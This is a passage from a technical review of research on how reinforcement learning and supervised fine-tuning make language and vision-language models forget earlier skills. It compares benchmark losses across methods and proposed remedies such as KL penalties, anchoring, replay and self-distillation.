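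The table's target scores, average change and first column of worst changes come from GRPO with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The last two columns give the worst change for GRPO without weight decay and GRPO with a KL penalty. All changes are percentages of the starting score, calculated from the published benchmark scores.

| Model and task | Target score | Average change | Worst change | Worst, no weight decay | Worst, KL penalty |
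|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Navigation | 3.5 → 70.8 | +0.4 | −40.5 | −15.2 | −33.2 |
| 2B, MedBookVQA | 49.4 → 94.7 | +3.3 | −31.4 | −67.4 | −36.0 |
| 2B, Puzzle | 23.8 → 82.2 | −0.7 | −24.8 | −26.9 | −28.4 |
| 4B, Navigation | 27.6 → 93.4 | +8.5 | −1.2 | −27.3 | −6.3 |
| 4B, MedBookVQA | 49.8 → 95.8 | 0.0 | −25.0 | −14.5 | −16.8 |
| 4B, Puzzle | 27.5 → 88.2 | −4.6 | −25.8 | −50.2 | −7.8 |
| 8B, Navigation | 28.7 → 89.7 | +3.1 | −15.0 | −18.6 | −14.2 |
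| 8B, MedBookVQA | 44.1 → 99.5 | +11.1 | −8.1 | −21.8 | −7.6 |
| 8B, Puzzle | 28.8 → 90.8 | +2.6 | −28.5 | −28.2 | −9.6 |

(The average for 8B Navigation is uncertain, because two different benchmarks carry an identical score and error in that run, perhaps through a copying mistake.)

The 67.4% fall came from training the smallest model on medical images without weight decay. Its score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects a picture contains, dropped from 82.5 to 26.9. All ten benchmarks fell in this run, by about 36% on average, so an ordinary average would have shown the damage. In other runs, the average hid the losses. After Navigation training with weight decay, the 2B model's average rose by 0.4% while its CountBenchQA score fell from 82.5 to 49.1. The 4B model's average did not change after training on medical images, but its score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with diagrams,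 fell from 39.6 to 29.7.

The study compared several training methods, and 68 of its runs learned the target task well enough to be included in the main comparison. In 20 of those runs, the average score fell by less than 5% or rose, while the score on the worst benchmark fell by more than 20%.

In the worst case, after the medical training, the models still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but they described objects that were not in the picture, jumped to an answer or stopped checking their work. Unreadable answers therefore do not seem to explain the fall in scores. An unlucky run does not explain the Navigation result for the 2B model either, because Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and the worst fall, computed from the averaged scores, was 41.1%.

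The researchers' scores do not support their claim that weight decay encourages forgetting and that removing it modestly improves retention. Without weight decay, the worst fall was larger in six of the nine cases, and in one of the other three the difference was negligible. The biggest apparent benefit of removing it, for Navigation at 2B, came in a run that reached only 34.4% on the target task and gained less than half as much there as the run with weight decay. The researchers also searched over learning rates, so the runs being compared may differ in learning rate as well as weight decay.

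### The KL penalty, SFT and other models

The KL penalty, with weights between 0.001 and 0.01, clearly reduced the worst fall in four of the nine cases. In the other five, it made little difference or coincided with a larger fall. Even with the penalty, all three 2B models lost between 28% and 36% on at least one benchmark. The penalty worked better at the two larger sizes, where the worst fall was under 10% in four of the six cases.

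SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO when the models were trained on medical images, the one task that both methods learned to a similar level at every model size. The 2B model's CountBenchQA score fell by 78.8% after SFT. The 4B model's MathVision score fell by 72% after SFT, compared with 25% after GRPO with weight decay. The 8B model scored zero after SFT on three benchmarks where it had previously scored between 68% and 86%. It still scored 78% on the MathVista mathematics test, so the zeros were probably due to answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read.

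SFT therefore caused more forgetting than GRPO, as in the earlier comparisons of SFT and RLVR, but the gap is not always wide. The 2B model lost an average of 42% across the ten benchmarks after SFT and 36% after GRPO without weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues also trained two models from other families, InternVL3.5-1B and Gemma 4 E2B, on medical images. With GRPO, the largest drop in performance was 56.6% for InternVL and 13.4% for Gemma. Adding the KL penalty more than halved InternVL's largest drop, to 25.6%, but almost quadrupled Gemma's, to 52.7%, so the penalty's effect on one model did not predict its effect on the other. These runs used a single learning rate for every form of reinforcement learning, and tuning it might have changed how the methods ranked.

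Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in four text-only models than in the vision-language models. The large losses in the vision-language models are therefore only a limited guide to the mathematics, law and tool-use cases that make up most of the literature.

### Anchoring the model with random text

The same study found a way to prevent most of the damage, which its inventors call content-free anchoring. Before training, they generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and record the starting model's predictions of the next token at each position. During training, they feed some of these sequences to the model and penalise it for changing its predictions:

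penalty = λ × average over positions of w × ‖ Σᵥ [π(v) − π0(v)] eᵥ ‖² / d

Here eᵥ is the list of d numbers that the model uses to represent token v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so moving probability from one word to a near-synonym adds little to the penalty. The weight w is largest where the starting model splits most of its probability among a few plausible tokens.

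With anchoring, the worst fall stayed between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations of model and task, which is close to measurement noise. The models still learned their tasks, so they did not have to lose other skills to do so. The 2B model reached 87.0% on Navigation, higher than with any other method in the main comparison. Surprisingly, anchors made from random text protected object counting, even though the image-processing part of the model does not process text. Anchors made from real images and questions did worse on 2B Navigation with the same number of sequences, with a worst fall of 14.1%.

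### Opposite effects from the same mathematics data

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how much the outcome depends on the starting model. They ran GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. They trained two models this way: Qwen3-14B-Base, on which Huan and colleagues had found that GRPO preserved other skills, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT.

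Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many out-of-domain tasks. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Huan and colleagues' favourable result therefore depends on more than the training data and the algorithm.

Gemma is closer than Qwen to the usual case of further training on a finished chat model. Some difference in Qwen's favour is expected because it began as a base model, with less instruction-following ability to lose. But the two models also have different developers and pretraining, and this experiment cannot separate these causes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences to changes in which reasoning strategies each model prefers.

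Changing the data also changed the side effects. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training set improved its programming but not all of its other skills.

After SFT, Gemma declined on every out-of-domain task. Qwen declined on many but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A larger Qwen model had written the SFT answers, so they were probably closer to what the Qwen student would have written than to what Gemma would have. As in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT's learning rate was fifty times GRPO's, which weakens the comparison between the two methods.

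### Several tasks in a row

Developers who keep updating a deployed model train it on one task after another, so forgetting can build up over more rounds of training. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this case with five sets of visual problems released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

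Luo and colleagues deliberately chose recent material. Lai and colleagues, who had reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning resists forgetting, used datasets two to seven years older than the model they trained. Its pretraining data might have included similar questions, which would make those skills easier to keep. As a check, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the correct answers, and found that the new tasks were generally less familiar than the old ones.

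The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first column is the average score on five tasks, each measured right after training on that task. The second is the average on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. The last is the average on 11 other benchmarks, on which the model averaged 59.5 before this training.

| Training | After each task | At the end | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
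| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | not given |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes the ratio ρ for a whole answer instead of for each token. CPO, the researchers' own method, discourages further changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks.

No training followed the fifth task, so the losses fell on the first four. These lost an average of 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with SFT. The other benchmarks, which are out-of-domain tasks in the usual sense, lost 6.4 points with GRPO and 14.6 with SFT. RLVR therefore caused considerable forgetting, but SFT caused more than twice as much. GRPO's average again combined large losses and gains. RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, fell from 68.2 to 47.6, while MathVista rose from 56.9 to 65.1.

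For the 4B model, the KL penalty cut the loss over the sequence from 10.9 points to 6.5 and reduced initial learning by less than a point. The benefit was not consistent across the three model sizes. Luo and colleagues point out that GRPO computes the penalty on prompts from the task it is learning, whereas forgetting happens on prompts from other tasks. The penalty limits changes in the model's behavior on those other prompts only if they are similar enough to the ones used in training.

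CPO nearly eliminated forgetting in this experiment, but it was unreliable when Kumar and colleagues adapted it to single-task training by dividing each run into three parts and treating them as successive tasks. After training on medical images, the 8B model lost 64.7% on one benchmark, far more than with plain GRPO. CPO was not designed for such runs, but the result is a reason not to adopt a remedy based on only one kind of test.

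In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained models on tasks in sequence, using two sequences of text tasks for Qwen3-4B and three of visual tasks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 2.47 points, compared with 13.6 points in *RL Forgets!*.

The tasks within each sequence were similar, such as ten algorithmic puzzles or several kinds of spatial problem. To see whether the ten algorithmic tasks helped one another, the researchers compared their gradients, the directions in which training on each task pushes the weights. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The average cosine was 0.345, and 82% of pairs had a positive cosine, so a step that helped one puzzle usually helped the others a little. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, accuracy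 kept rising while the model trained on later tasks.

This plausibly explains the low forgetting, but it also limits the conclusion. The 2.47 points measure forgetting on similar tasks, and the same model might have lost more on unrelated skills such as following a format or reading documents. Training was also short, since each sequence split 500 steps among its tasks, leaving 50 for each of the ten puzzles.

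Although the models forgot little, training on the tasks in sequence reached only 88% of the final scores of joint training (training on all the tasks together), mostly because the models learned each new task less well. Penalising divergence from the model as it was before each task improved retention but hindered learning by almost as much. Replaying prompts from earlier tasks worked better, as long as the current model wrote new answers to them. On the algorithmic sequence, this raised the final average from 49.9% to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% of joint training, whereas replaying old answers gave 47.5%. Across all five sequences, the gain from replay came from better learning, and retention was slightly worse than without replay.

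### Smaller losses in text models

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether RLVR causes forgetting in instruction-tuned text models. They trained three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*, including IFEval and MMLU. Ordinary training of all the weights lowered the models' average scores on these benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.1 points, while raising the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 83.2%.

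Training fewer weights did not guarantee less forgetting. The largest loss in the study, 5.4 points, came from either LoRA or updating a random selection of the model's weights, both of which train only a small number of values. The learning rates for these two methods were at least a hundred times higher than for ordinary training, which may have contributed to the loss. In CapTrack, by contrast, LoRA reduced the damage from SFT, but the model also learned less.

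Lu and colleagues propose Deletion Tuning, which learns a few weights to set to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Under GRPO, it deleted fewer than 0.05% of the weights, and the average score on the six benchmarks stayed within a point of its starting value throughout. On GSM8K, Deletion Tuning matched ordinary GRPO in the 8B model, at 83.6%, but in the 1B model it reached only 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary GRPO. The smallest model may therefore have been protected from forgetting partly because it learned less.

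An average score can also hide losses within the target task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked how often a model solved each problem during training. If its success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, they record a gain of 60 points and an unrecovered loss of 30 points.

One experiment used the successful answers from GRPO runs for SFT, once in the order GRPO produced them and once shuffled. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, the original order led to an average gain of 41.8 points and an unrecovered loss of 12.4. Shuffling the same answers cut the loss to 4.3, so the order of the data was itself a cause of forgetting. GRPO gets no signal from problems that the model always solves, so it does nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve them while the model learns others. Mixing earlier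 successes back into GRPO's training reduced the losses. These results only concern skills covered by the training data, so they are not evidence about out-of-domain tasks.

### Why these results differ from the reassuring ones

Unfamiliar training tasks may partly explain the forgetting, as Luo and colleagues argue, but the evidence is weak. Kumar and colleagues compared how far above chance each model started on its target task with how well it kept its other skills. The correlation was 0.395, which could easily be due to chance with only nine cases. They emphasize the 4B model on Navigation, which began with real ability at the task and lost only 1.2% on its worst benchmark. But the same model lost 27.3% without weight decay, and the 8B model, which started from almost the same score, lost 15% even with it. Training on medical images caused the largest drop, even though the models started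 far above chance.

There is stronger evidence that vision contributes to forgetting. Kumar and colleagues found that text-only models forgot far less than vision-language models, and Lu and colleagues measured only small losses in text models. Phan and colleagues also found that RLVR on reasoning problems mainly damaged a visual skill, locating objects. One possible reason is that the reward checks only the final answer. If the wording of a question gives enough clues, a model can raise its reward while relying less on the picture. This would be consistent with models inventing objects and skipping checks after the medical training. But models trained on the visual sequences in *Beyond Forgetting* forgot little, at least on related tasks, so images alone are not enough to cause forgetting.

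The length of training relative to the amount of data may also matter. MedBookVQA has about 1,400 training questions, so a run of 600 steps must go through them repeatedly unless each step uses only two or three. Cheng and colleagues went through their 48,000 problems about twice, and Lu and colleagues through theirs three times. Several of the models trained on medical images scored above 99% on the target test, up from less than 50%. They are unlikely to have learned that much medicine from 1,400 questions, and more likely found a shortcut or, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, memorised associations between images and answers. Stopping earlier might have kept the useful part of the gain and avoided some of the damage.

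The remaining difference is in how researchers measure forgetting. Text models can also lose a lot on one task while their average falls only slightly, as the IFEval scores in Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs showed. Chen and colleagues reported a slight average improvement on five other tasks after training their Llama model with GRPO on number puzzles. That average could reflect no real change on any of the tasks, or it could equally reflect a serious loss on one and gains on the rest.

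## Which part of the training method protects old abilities

RLVR and ordinary SFT differ in at least four ways: where the answers come from, whether training makes wrong answers less likely, whether it weights answers by their advantages, and whether it includes a KL penalty. Any of these could explain why RLVR usually causes less forgetting, but they need very different amounts of compute. Generating new answers throughout training takes far more than adding a KL penalty to SFT.

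### Four objectives on chemistry questions

Shenfeld and colleagues separated two features of training methods, where the answers come from and whether wrong answers are used. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives, one for each combination.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
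| Stored answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0. This amounts to sampling from the current model at each step and running SFT on the answers that pass the check. SimPO is a preference method like DPO, but it has no reference model. Its preferred answers were the SFT data, and its rejected answers were wrong ones from an external model. The loss in this experiment was

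L(SimPO) = − log σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − 1 )

The loss is 0.69 when the preferred answer is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, and falls to 0.05 when it is 55 times as likely. The researchers chose SimPO because simply raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones made training unstable.

1–0 Reinforce had much the same trade-off between chemistry accuracy and old skills as GRPO, and SimPO's resembled SFT's. So in this experiment, training on fresh answers protected old skills whether or not the model also learned from its incorrect answers.

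The result comes from one small model and one task. The learning rates also weaken the comparison with SimPO. They were the same as for SFT, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and even the lowest is ten times the rate at which DPO caused little forgetting in CapTrack's matched comparison. The experiment is good evidence that RLVR can preserve old abilities without training on wrong answers, but weaker evidence that preference training on stored answers must cause as much forgetting as SFT.

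### The KL penalty and the advantage estimate

Chen and colleagues tested the other two differences. They repeated their GRPO runs without the KL penalty. The trade-off between gain and drop was similar in every case except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their GRPO runs, so the penalty cannot be the main reason for the low forgetting in these text models. It may still help in particular cases, as it did in some of the vision-language experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

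To test the advantage estimate, Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which weights each answer by its raw reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers have no effect, so REINFORCE is nearly the same as 1–0 Reinforce. On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE caused no average drop in either of the two larger models. Models also learned less with it than with GRPO. On Countdown, for example, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

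The researchers conclude that REINFORCE caused as little forgetting as GRPO, but their IFEval results fit this poorly. Llama gained about 18 points with either method, but lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Qwen gained only 5.7 points with REINFORCE and lost 2.9 on other tasks, while with SFT it gained 24.2 and lost 5.6, so REINFORCE lost more old ability for each point gained. The advantage estimate mostly affects how much the model learns, but on IFEval it may also have protected old skills.

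These results are relevant to the rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, which later papers describe differently. Chen and colleagues describe it as a claim that one form of advantage estimate restrains the model, and Shenfeld and colleagues as a claim about learning from wrong answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, give a broader version, in which reward-guided updates themselves restrain the model. Five of these researchers also worked on the paper by Lai and colleagues.

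The two narrower versions do not explain the chemistry, MMLU and Countdown results, where methods that used neither wrong answers nor GRPO's advantages caused little forgetting. The broader version is harder to rule out, because even 1–0 Reinforce uses the reward to select which samples to train on. It also weights each problem by how often the model currently solves it. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, nine of every ten samples contribute nothing to training. An SFT dataset with one correct answer per problem gives that problem the same weight as an easy one. Sampling from the current model therefore changes how much each problem counts as well as how the answers are worded.

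### How close the answers must be to the model

Comparing three kinds of SFT gives a cleaner test of whether the source of the answers matters, because the loss stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU using each kind. Ordinary SFT used answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct answers, and Iterative-SFT used correct answers that the model newly generated at the start of each epoch. Ordinary SFT and Self-SFT both caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT caused little or none, and its target accuracy was similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT.

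Iterative-SFT has no KL penalty, does not lower the probability of wrong answers, and uses no advantages. Regenerating the training answers each epoch was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, at least at these learning rates. Iterative-SFT is also more efficient than RLVR, since the model can generate each epoch's answers in one batch.

Self-SFT's failure is surprising because its training answers came from the starting model. It may have failed because SFT keeps raising the probability of the same stored answers after the model has learned to produce them. A lower learning rate might also have helped, as it did when Joshi and colleagues reran ordinary SFT. When Lin and Han (described below) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on their own answers, IFEval scores fell by only 1.5 and 2.4 points. They used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues report using the higher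 of these rates for models of similar size.

SFT on answers saved from an earlier RL run can limit forgetting almost as well as RL itself. Chen and colleagues saved the answers from a GRPO run and later used them for SFT. The gains were slightly smaller than with GRPO, and the forgetting was only slightly greater. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between gains and forgetting. The protection seems to come from using answers that stay close to what the model would write as it improves. Obtaining these answers still requires running RLVR first.

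Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied the source and quantity of SFT answers more finely. They trained base models on mathematics and measured improvement on twelve general benchmarks, so their results show how gains spread and are only indirect evidence about forgetting. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised the general average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than GRPO, but answers from the GRPO-trained model worked better than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% from the GRPO-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better still, so the answers closest to the base model's own output were not always the best.

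The number of answers also mattered. GRPO had sampled eight answers per problem, while SFT had used one. The GRPO run produced 39,000 correct answers, and expanding the SFT set from about 15,000 answers to that number brought its general average close to GRPO's. When Hou and colleagues then added 98,000 answers with wrong results, SFT matched GRPO, even though SFT imitates wrong answers and GRPO makes them less likely. The researchers suggest that many of these answers contain useful steps before the mistake. With the larger dataset, SFT on a mixture of 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat GRPO on general reasoning.

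Part of the general improvement comes from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%, the base model scored 9.2% and the GRPO model 45.7%. The model fine-tuned with SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, which suggests that the grading program could not read most of its answers. The model fine-tuned on answers from the GRPO-trained model scored 19.4%. Training on answers closer to the model's own may therefore have helped partly by keeping the format readable, which is different from improving its reasoning.

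### Retention through the loss function

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that the loss function also matters, and that training on answers close to the model's own is not enough to protect old abilities. They collected mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, to correct the mistakes while changing as little as possible. They discarded corrected answers that differed from the original by more than 60%. This left about 4,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, each with the model's wrong answer and a similarly worded correct one.

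SFT on the corrected answers improved mathematics but lowered IFEval. DPO on the pairs did not lower it. To find out whether DPO's use of wrong answers made the difference, Lin and Han created Reward-SFT, which uses only the correct answer but measures its probability against the starting model:

r = β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π0(y⁺|x) ]

L(Reward-SFT) = − log σ(r)

Apart from the constant β, the gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by 1 − σ(r). At the start, r is zero and the multiplier is 0.5. Suppose the answer has 300 tokens and training makes each about 10% more likely. The whole answer's log-probability then rises by about 30. With β = 0.1, r is 3 and the multiplier falls to 0.05. Training on that answer has almost stopped, even if the model is still far from certain to write it.

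Reward-SFT makes smaller updates once an answer has become sufficiently more likely than before, whereas ordinary SFT does so only when the answer is nearly certain. Lin and Han overstate this difference when they say that ordinary SFT updates the model just as strongly even when an answer is already very likely, because the SFT gradient also shrinks as each token's probability approaches 1.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks. In Connect4, the model must list the winning moves for both players in 500 positions from the board game. SPoT is the researchers' own method, and the table shows the simpler of its two versions. It adds to Reward-SFT a second term that makes the wrong answer less likely than it was at the start of training.

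| Training | Mathematics (target) | GPQA-Diamond | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own answers | 41.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 47.3 | 49.1 | 3.1 | 81.5 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT on corrected answers | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
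| SPoT | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |

Lin and Han report that Reward-SFT, which trains without wrong answers, preserved instruction following about as well as DPO. But Reward-SFT lowered the mathematics score by 1.5 points and DPO raised it by only 0.1, so neither result shows that the loss function protects old skills while a model learns something useful. The models did change, since their Connect4 scores roughly tripled. SPoT is better evidence because it raised the mathematics score by 4.7 points while scores on IFEval and GPQA-Diamond also rose.

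In this experiment, wrong answers did more to help the model learn than to help it keep old abilities. Training on a corrected answer alone also makes the original mistake more likely, because the two answers share most of their text. Lin and Han observed this with SFT and Reward-SFT. SPoT adds a term that counteracts this effect. The two terms largely cancel on the shared text, so most of the change occurs where the answers differ.

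On Qwen3-8B, SPoT also used a lower learning rate (10⁻⁶) than the SFT runs (5 × 10⁻⁶). IFEval scores fell steadily during SFT on the corrected answers, so a shorter run or a lower learning rate would presumably have caused less forgetting. Reward-SFT in effect stops early on each answer, and the experiment does not show whether it would beat ordinary SFT with well-chosen settings.

GRPO caused some forgetting in this study. It raised the average score on three mathematics competitions by 11.6 points, nearly twice as much as the second version of SPoT, but lowered the Connect4 score by 3.2 points and the IFEval score by 1.8. Training on fresh answers therefore did not fully protect old skills, though the model also learned more with GRPO than with SPoT.

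Lin and Han's results are compatible with earlier findings that cast doubt on the KL constraint, although they present them as contradictory. Chen and colleagues showed that GRPO usually does not need a KL penalty when the model trains on its own fresh answers. A loss that uses the starting model as a reference may still help when the answers come from elsewhere.

### Whether the reference model explains the conflict with SimPO

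SimPO and DPO both learn from stored pairs, but SimPO caused forgetting like SFT in one experiment, while DPO preserved instruction following in the other. DPO's reference model could explain the difference. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −200 and the rejected answer −150. The SimPO loss starts at 51 and stays high until training has closed the whole gap of 50. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 regardless of the gap, because it measures only the change from the starting model. With β = 0.1, its push on the model falls to a tenth of its initial strength once the gap has narrowed by about 29. DPO can therefore largely stop changing the model while the preferred answer is still less likely than the rejected one.

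DPO, which uses a reference model, can change a model more than SimPO, which doesn't. If the preferred answer is already far more likely than the rejected one, SimPO barely changes the model, while DPO still widens the gap. SimPO would cause more change only if many of the preferred answers were initially less likely than the rejected ones, which is plausible when different outside models wrote them.

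This explanation is a hypothesis because neither group ran SimPO and DPO on the same pairs. Their experiments also differed in ways that could produce the same result. The SimPO pairs came entirely from outside models, whereas Lin and Han used the model's own mistakes with small corrections. The lowest learning rate for SimPO was ten times the rate for SPoT.

Another test suggests that a reference model helps when the training answers were written by another model. Lin and Han trained with the second version of SPoT on 2,000 of Gemini's solutions instead of the corrected ones. The IFEval score fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 when they ran SFT on 4,000 such solutions. But GPQA-Diamond fell by 6.3 points and mathematics by 2.7, so the protection was far from complete. In *METIS-SPECS*, DPO also lowered a vision-language model's benchmark score by eight points, despite using a reference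 model, when the preferred answers came from a model with a very different style.

Adding an ordinary SFT term can remove some of the protection against forgetting. When Lin and Han combined DPO with SFT, the IFEval score fell from 83.0 to 81.5, whereas SPoT raised it to 84.1 in the same comparison. CapTrack's DPO runs also included an SFT term, but with a smaller weight, and caused little forgetting on average, so the weight may matter.

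### Limits of on-policy self-distillation

Self-distillation also trains on the model's own newly generated answers, so it should cause little forgetting if forgetting depends only on where the answers come from. Wang and colleagues tested this with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). As in SDFT, the student learns from a teacher version of the same model. In SDPO, the teacher is given a correct solution.

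Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length, was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The table shows its average score on ten benchmarks after each stage. One version of SDPO keeps the teacher fixed during each stage, while the other moves the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the student's with each update.

| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
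|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Then science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Then tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Then programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

With a fixed teacher, SDPO matched GRPO's average for the first two stages. It raised the score on AIME, a mathematics test, from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But it lowered the score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it by less than a point. During the tool-use stage, SDPO's tool-use score fell from 48.5% to 37.4%, although the same training had raised it when it was the first stage. Forgetting therefore doesn't fully explain the later decline, because the model was also failing to learn the new task.

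The moving teacher led to a complete collapse, in which the model endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. The model had picked up this habit in the mathematics and science stages, and the tool-use format did not require it. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command too often, the teacher learns the habit from the student, and the teacher then rewards the student for it. Excluding some tokens from the loss reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

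Updating the teacher less often can avoid some of these problems. In single-task mathematics training, the moving teacher led to an average score of 65.3% on five benchmarks, below the starting model's 67.4%. Updating the teacher by a similar total amount, but only every ten steps, raised the average to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every ten steps gave 72.9%, slightly better than never updating the teacher.

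Different learning rates again complicate the comparison with GRPO. Following earlier work, SDPO used 10⁻⁵ and GRPO 10⁻⁶. The best rate may differ between the two losses, but SDPO's higher rate may simply have changed the weights too much. After mathematics training, the researchers averaged the SDPO model's weights with the starting model's, which halved the change. The averaged model scored 51.7% on AIME, still well above GRPO, and 62.3% on GPQA, close to GRPO's 62.8%. Its ZebraLogic score of 76.4% remained below GRPO's 80.8%. Smaller weight changes would probably have reduced the forgetting but not eliminated it.

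Joshi and colleagues found that the closely related SDFT caused average drops of only 2 to 3 points on chemistry and tool use when they chose its settings for both learning and retention. On-policy self-distillation can thus preserve most old skills on average, but sampling from the current model does not protect them at every learning rate or with every teacher.

*Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization* (Tian and Long, 2026) reports that models trained with SDPO and three related methods began to fail some questions they had answered correctly earlier in training, even as their overall scores rose. In one example, the model solved a problem at epochs 25 and 50 but failed it at epoch 75. When this happened, the internal representations of the answer, which had formed distinct clusters, became less clearly separated. A penalty that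 kept the representations arranged more like the teacher's generally reduced these reversals.

This is weaker evidence about forgetting in the sense used here. When a model samples its responses, some answers will change from right to wrong by chance, and the questions affected may not test out-of-domain skills. The evidence also doesn't show that the blurring of the clusters caused the errors. The improvement from the penalty fits that explanation, but the penalty also limits other changes to the model.

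Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why self-distillation might change a model more than necessary. The student trains on text it samples itself, but the teacher determines what it learns from that text. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, using short and long solutions equally often. The smallest change that raises its success rate to 80%, as measured by KL(π ‖ π0), makes each kind of solution appear 40% of the time, with a divergence of 0.33. If the teacher has seen a short solution, the student may instead learn to give short solutions 70% of the time and long ones 10%. Its success rate is the same, but the divergence is 0.59.

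They prove that, at the same success rate, imitating the teacher never produces a smaller divergence than this minimum and usually produces a larger one. They compare self-distillation with the closest possible solution, which GRPO may not reach in practice. To conclude that extra divergence means extra forgetting, they also have to assume that a model forgets more when it moves further from its starting point on the new task.

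## Whether divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, KL(π0 ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the target task, predicts how much a model forgets, whether it was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. They call this relationship an "empirical forgetting law", and Wang and colleagues' argument about self-distillation depends on it.

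Such a law would be useful because it needs no data from old tasks. Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's output on those tasks, but a chat model has too many old tasks to list. A developer training a model on chemistry questions could use those questions alone to calculate the divergence, and lower the learning rate or stop training if the divergence grew too large. This might also protect skills that nobody had thought to test.

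The law would also help explain why RLVR forgets less than SFT. In the chemistry experiment with four objectives, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO but diverged much less from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that policy-gradient methods settle on a solution close to that model.

### A small network with several correct answers

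Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier, because reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to run to completion hundreds of times. In the task, called ParityMNIST, the classifier labels pictures of handwritten digits with a digit from 0 to 9. A label is correct if it is odd or even like the digit in the picture, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Language tasks are similar when many differently worded answers are correct.

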